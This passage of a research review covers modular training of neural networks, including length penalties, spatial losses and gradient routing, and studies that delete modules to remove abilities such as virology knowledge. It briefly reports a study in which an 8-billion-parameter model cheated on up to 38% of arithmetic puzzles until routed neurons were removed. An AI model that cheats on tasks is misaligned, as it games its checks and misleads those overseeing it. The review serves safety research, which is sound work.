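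The penalty also takes little compute, because it needs only a few operations per weight in each step, however many tokens the step covers. The connection lengths need little memory, since a program can calculate them from the neurons' positions. Swapping neurons would be harder when a model's weights are spread over many chips, but the amount of computation alone is unlikely to prevent a larger test.

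### Swaps in other networks, and neurons that move

Liu's later work applied the swaps to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, though not at a larger scale. In the nested voting task of *KAN 2.0*, nine bits form three groups of three, and the output is the majority of the three group majorities. This structure was visible in the Kolmogorov–Arnold network even before the swaps, which only made the diagram neater. In the multilayer perceptron, the first layer had some signs of the groups, but the overall structure was unclear with or without swaps.

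The same paper describes a way to find the parts of a function without looking at the wiring. If a function is a sum of one part that uses x₁ and another that uses x₂, changing x₂ does not affect how steeply the output rises with x₁, so the mixed second derivative is zero. For example, it is zero for x₁² + x₂² but 1 for x₁x₂. In two simple examples, tests of this kind recovered the correct structure from both types of network after enough training. Because they need no drawing or neuron positions, they could be more useful than BIMT when a network is too large to draw. But the results can depend on the seed and the chosen threshold, and second derivatives can be unreliable because training fits only the function's values.

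Erb and colleagues tied wiring to distance more tightly. In their networks, the strength of each connection is 1 divided by the distance between its neurons, so training adjusts positions instead of individual weights. A further trained value for each neuron determines whether its outgoing connections are positive or negative. This greatly reduces the number of parameters, but at a cost in accuracy on handwritten digits:

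| Network | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | 2,048 | 10,576 | 92.2% |
| Ordinary, similar number of parameters | 14 | 11,140 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, same width | 2,048 | 1,628,170 | 97.5% |

According to Erb and colleagues, the gap arises because moving one neuron changes all its connections at once. This also makes it difficult to form separate modules. Suppose a hidden neuron is 0.5 away from two outputs, so both connections have strength 2. The outputs can then be at most 1 apart. A second hidden neuron that is 0.5 away from one of them is at most 1.5 away from the other, so it must also connect to that output with a strength of at least 0.67.

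No weight can reach zero either, because distances are finite. Pruning gets around this by removing connections entirely. When Erb and colleagues pruned 80% of the connections during training, the network kept nearly all its accuracy, but they did not test whether the remaining connections formed modules. BIMT avoids these constraints because distance affects only the penalty on a weight. The spiking networks of Mészáros and colleagues also keep weights and positions separate, so they may be a better model for combining BIMT with learned positions.

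### The nearest tests in language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a large language or vision model trained with a weight penalty that depends on connection length. Several projects have given language models a spatial layout in other ways.

*TopoLM* (2024) comes closest. It describes a transformer with 12 blocks of 16 attention heads each, trained with an extra spatial loss that encourages neighbouring neurons to respond alike. This loss stands in for wiring length and takes little compute. The validation loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same model without the spatial loss. If these are the usual natural-log losses, the spatial model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) was about 12% higher.

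This shows that a model of that size can learn language under a spatial constraint with moderate drawbacks. But the constraint acts on activity, so two distant neurons can keep a strong connection without a direct penalty. It also directly rewards a match between location and function, whereas BIMT rewards short wiring, which may or may not lead neurons with similar functions to cluster. Spatial clusters in such a model are therefore not evidence of what a wiring penalty would produce.

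*Topoformer* (2025) uses local connectivity in a BERT-style model, which learns to fill in missing words. Features became spatially organised in every layer without a significant loss of performance. *TopoNets* (2025) adds a spatial loss to convolutional networks and transformers, and reports similar organisation in vision and language models. Both papers make it more plausible that a spatial constraint can work in a large network. However, function can change gradually from place to place without forming separate modules.

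The largest models trained to form modules have no neuron positions. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) worked with language models of up to 32 billion parameters. They divided the weights into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and labelled every training example with a domain, such as legal text or mathematics. For each group, they compared the gradients from different domains, which determine how training on each domain would change the weights.

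If the domains require similar changes, the group moves towards a shared module. If one domain requires large changes that the others do not, the group moves towards that domain's own module. With two domains and gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), for example, the score is about 1 for the shared module and about −0.5 for the first domain's module. With gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the scores are 0 and about 0.9. Each module's weights then learn mainly from its own domain.

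Meng and colleagues report that their method improved perplexity more on average than the others they compared, so training for modularity need not make a large model worse. But their method fixes one specialised module per domain in advance, so it finds which weights suit a known division, while BIMT is meant to find a division that nobody has specified. Their modules are also groups of weights that learn together, and the method does not remove the connections between them.

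### Which obstacles are known and which are untested

The shared order of the residual stream and the effect of LayerNorm are real technical problems, because they follow from how transformers work. Another is that large networks have too many connections for a drawing to show their modules. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has almost 17 million connections, and pruning 99% of them would still leave about 168,000 lines, so researchers would have to find modules automatically. The extended Louvain algorithm of Soligo and colleagues took time roughly proportional to the number of connections, but they ran it only on small networks. Collecting activations took most of the time, and they suggest doing this separately for smaller regions of a large network.

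It is unknown whether a length penalty would produce modules in a language model, or how much it would reduce accuracy. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues show that a model of code can contain simple circuits, but those models needed far more computation than ordinary ones, and their circuits kept many connections to the rest of the network. A length penalty might separate such circuits, or it might equally produce local wiring with no boundaries, as it may have done on handwritten digits.

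Liu and colleagues ask whether fine-tuning an existing language model with BIMT could make it easier to interpret, which would avoid training one from scratch. Results from game-playing agents are slightly encouraging. Soligo and colleagues got their best results by leaving the penalty out for the first 20% of training and then raising it gradually, so the networks had already learned useful computations before the penalty reorganised them. But a language model has far more abilities to lose, and a penalty could damage rare ones that have little effect on the average loss.

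A first experiment could avoid the worst technical problems by applying the length penalty and swaps only to the hidden neurons inside each block's multilayer perceptron, while keeping the residual stream in a fixed order. These neurons are not part of the stream, so swapping them does not affect other blocks. LayerNorm could stay in place because it acts on the stream, but it would still link any modules that share the stream. The experiment would therefore test whether the hidden neurons form groups that recur across seeds, not whether the whole model splits into separate modules. Researchers could compare the result with plain L1 at the same loss and sparsity.

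## Whether cutting out a module removes one ability and spares the rest

If an ability is located in one part of a network, deleting that part might remove the ability. This could be useful when the same knowledge helps both vaccine researchers and people who want to make a biological weapon. The knockouts in earlier sections show that disabling a module changes what a BIMT network does, but a successful removal must eliminate one ability and leave the others intact.

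### What a removal has to show

The surest way to keep an ability out of a network is data filtering, which means leaving out the data that teaches it. Filtering is expensive if different users need different abilities, because each combination requires its own training run. But a filtered network provides a standard for judging a deletion, which succeeds if:

1. The target ability falls to the level of a network that never trained on the relevant data.
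2. The other abilities survive.
3. Brief retraining does not restore the ability faster than it would teach it to the filtered network.

The third test matters because a network can fail at a task while still containing nearly everything it needs. If a deletion cuts only the last connection to an output, a few training steps may restore the ability. The comparison with a filtered network matters because training on one task often teaches a network much of another. For example, *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of only half the digits, and the network's compressed versions of the other digits still held enough information to reconstruct them well.

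BIMT's knockout experiment on modular addition doesn't show that removing a module spares other abilities, because the network has only one ability and every module contributes to the same answer. In the grid games, disabling a module suppresses movement along one axis and largely spares the others, but Soligo and colleagues report no retraining of the damaged agents.

### When deletion can be selective

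Deleting a group of neurons removes a single ability only if the group contributes to that ability's outputs and no others. But abilities often share steps. Suppose tasks A and B both need the product x₁x₂, and one group of neurons computes it for both. Deleting that group to remove A also damages B, while keeping it leaves part of A in place.

Plain L1 favours the shared group, because a second copy adds weights without saving any. A length penalty can favour a second copy when sharing requires a long connection. If the product has to travel an extra sideways distance D through a weight w to reach task B, sharing adds |w| × D to the penalty. A second copy adds c, the penalty on its own wiring. With w = 1 and c = 0.8, sharing adds less if D is 0.5, but a second copy adds less if D is 1.5. A length penalty could therefore make an ability easier to remove on its own, by favouring networks that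 duplicate shared steps.

The penalty depends on the wiring, not on what a developer wants to remove. A dangerous ability ends up in its own module only if that layout happens to have a low penalty. Developers could influence the result by fixing the outputs for two tasks at opposite ends of a layer. Di Ferdinando and colleagues criticised Jacobs and Jordan for using a layout that encouraged a particular division, but developers would want that effect here. Separating the outputs would not work in an ordinary language model, which uses the same output tokens to write about viruses and cookery, so developers would need another way to specify which knowledge goes where.

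### Sending chosen data to chosen neurons

With gradient routing, the developer chooses which neurons learn from particular training data by labelling that data and reserving neurons for it. The network makes its predictions as usual, but when it learns from a labelled example, a mask multiplies the gradient at each neuron in the chosen layers by a number the developer has set. If the mask is 1 for the reserved neurons and 0 for the others in those layers, the example changes the reserved neurons' incoming weights but not the others'.

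Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a transformer with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They targeted stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to the network, routed selected words from the target stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then trained the network briefly on the other stories to repair the damage, and tested how well it regained the removed ability when retrained on 64 target stories.

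When Cloud and colleagues had labelled every target story, data filtering made the removed ability hardest to restore by retraining. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing did better than filtering, which leaves unlabelled stories in the training data. They attribute this to what they call absorption, in which the reserved neurons, once they have learned something useful about forests, also reduce the error on unlabelled forest stories and so leave less for the other neurons to learn. However, gradient routing worsened performance on the remaining stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it became.

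In a larger test, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters. After deleting these neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two virology examples and recorded its lowest virology loss.

| Increase in loss over the original model | Virology text | General text |
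|---|---|---|
| Immediately after deletion | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair and retraining | 0.182 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone clearly failed the second test, because it damaged performance on general text more than on virology text. The effect became selective only after the repair, when virology loss had risen almost six times as much as loss on general text. This is decent evidence that some of the virology knowledge had been in the deleted neurons. But these increases are measured against the same model before deletion, so they do not show how close the result came to a model that had never seen virology text.

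### Comparisons with models that never saw the data

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In the original method, an example labelled as target data could still change the outgoing weights of neurons outside the reserved group. The new method blocks those changes, so these examples update only the reserved weights. When the model trains on data labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled data trains the whole network.

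Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They then deleted the reserved parts and retrained the model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Retraining steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
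|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The unlearning method scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the target data, but most of the knowledge remained easy to recover. With selective gradient masking, the knowledge was as hard to restore by retraining as it was with the stricter filter. The model trained with masking performed slightly worse in general than one trained normally, about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less computation.

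Some of the resistance to retraining may reflect this general damage. To check, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose initial training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general text. In the later stages of retraining, their method's recovery curve converged with that of the model whose filter removed only biology. That is still a good result, because a filtered model is the standard that deletion has to meet.

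They also measured how much knowledge from unlabelled data leaks into the rest of a network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000, or less than 1% as many. However, the two languages are probably easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology.

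Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several removable subjects in one model. They added one small module per subject to every block. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. On general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the shared weights learned to work with or without it.

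The main measure is the compute ratio, the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, deleting one module left a compute ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, compared with 0.65 for a model trained with those stories filtered out. The ratio for general performance was 0.94 for the modular model and 0.96 for the filtered one, so the deletion came close to passing the first two tests. The ratio on deadline stories stays as high as 0.61 because a model learns much of what it needs to predict them from stories about other things.

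Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. After deleting modules, they retrained the model on 512 passages from each deleted subject, about half a million tokens. It resisted recovery about as well as filtered models did, while a model that had gone through unlearning recovered nearly to the level of an ordinarily trained model. This pattern held for virology in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Larger models were still better at the deleted subject in absolute terms, which the compute ratio does not show because it compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size.

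The retraining budget was small, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the missing ability even in a model trained on filtered data. A simpler method did about as well as the modules in the main experiments. It trains a model on filtered data, then adds a separate set of small weight changes for each subject. Removing those changes leaves exactly the original filtered model. The modules did better than this method when half the training data had no labels and when several subjects were active at once.

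Developers can also use routing to remove unwanted behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) deleted the reserved neurons from a model with 8 billion parameters. The model cheated on up to 38% of arithmetic puzzles before the deletion and on almost none afterwards.

### Fixed clusters with no assigned contents

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, took an approach closer to BIMT. They divide the neurons into clusters of equal size before training, but training decides what each cluster does. They reward the network for a high clusterability score, which is the share of squared connection weight that lies inside clusters:

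clusterability = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

If two connections inside clusters have weight 2 and two connections between clusters have weight 1, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. Doubling every weight leaves the score unchanged, so unlike BIMT's penalty, the score does not push the whole network towards smaller weights. It also ignores the distance between connected neurons in different clusters.

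They tested networks with four clusters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ran each network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising deer. Another mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds, so deleting it to remove the network's ability to recognise ships would probably impair its recognition of the other two as well. BIMT has the same problem because it also lets training determine what each module does.

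The method also worked on modular addition, where a small transformer solved the task with a clusterability of 1 in every component. A score of 1 means that no connection weight crosses between clusters within a layer, but the clusters don't necessarily have different abilities. Like BIMT's modules, they may all contribute to the same answer.

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 small, an early language model, to form clusters. About 1% of the examples then depended on all four clusters, compared with about 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that clusters in a language model can become less dependent on each other, although the attention layers and the residual stream still connect them. They report no attempt to restore a lost ability by retraining, so it is unclear whether switching off a cluster removes knowledge or only blocks access to it.

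### A small test for length penalties

No study seems to have removed an ability from a network trained with a length penalty and then tested whether retraining restored it, though the experiments on grid games come closest. Soligo and colleagues note that gradient routing requires the user to choose both the data and the parameters, whereas their method does not. Not having to make these choices is useful for discovering modules, but it is a disadvantage when the user already knows which ability to remove.

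A small experiment could show whether a length penalty helps with removal at all. The network would have four inputs and two outputs, y_A = (x₁x₂ + x₃)² and y_B = (x₁x₂ + x₄)². Both tasks need the product x₁x₂, but the remaining steps are separate. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train BIMT and plain L1 networks on both tasks, matched for loss and number of remaining weights. Also train networks of both kinds on task B alone.
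2. For each hidden neuron, multiply the absolute weights along every path to each output and add up the products. Delete the neurons whose total for y_A exceeds their total for y_B by a margin chosen in advance.
3. Adjust only the bias of y_A, then measure the error on both tasks. For inputs between −1 and 1, a network that knows nothing about task A can do no better than give the average answer, with a squared error of about 0.26.
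4. Retrain all the networks on both tasks without a penalty, including those that had learned only task B, and record the error on task A at every step.

Before the last step, every idle or deleted neuron needs small random weights. If a neuron's weights and bias are all zero, its gradients are also zero and it cannot learn, which would make relearning look harder than it is. The networks trained only on task B need the same treatment, because the penalty will have left many of their neurons idle.

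A network trained only on task B already computes x₁x₂, which could help it learn task A quickly, so fast relearning after the deletion would not necessarily mean that the deletion had failed. The deletion would pass all three tests if the BIMT networks kept task B intact and relearned task A as slowly as networks trained only on task B learn it. If the matched L1 networks did just as well, sparsity would be enough to make the ability removable. If the L1 networks relearned task A faster or lost more of task B, the length penalty would have made the ability easier to remove.

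Repeating the experiment with a larger A would move the two outputs further apart. If the network then computed x₁x₂ twice, once near each output, that would confirm that distance can make a network duplicate a shared step. Deleting the copy near task A's output would then remove more of task A without harming task B. Training another group of networks with gradient routing would show how much a developer gains by choosing the location in advance.
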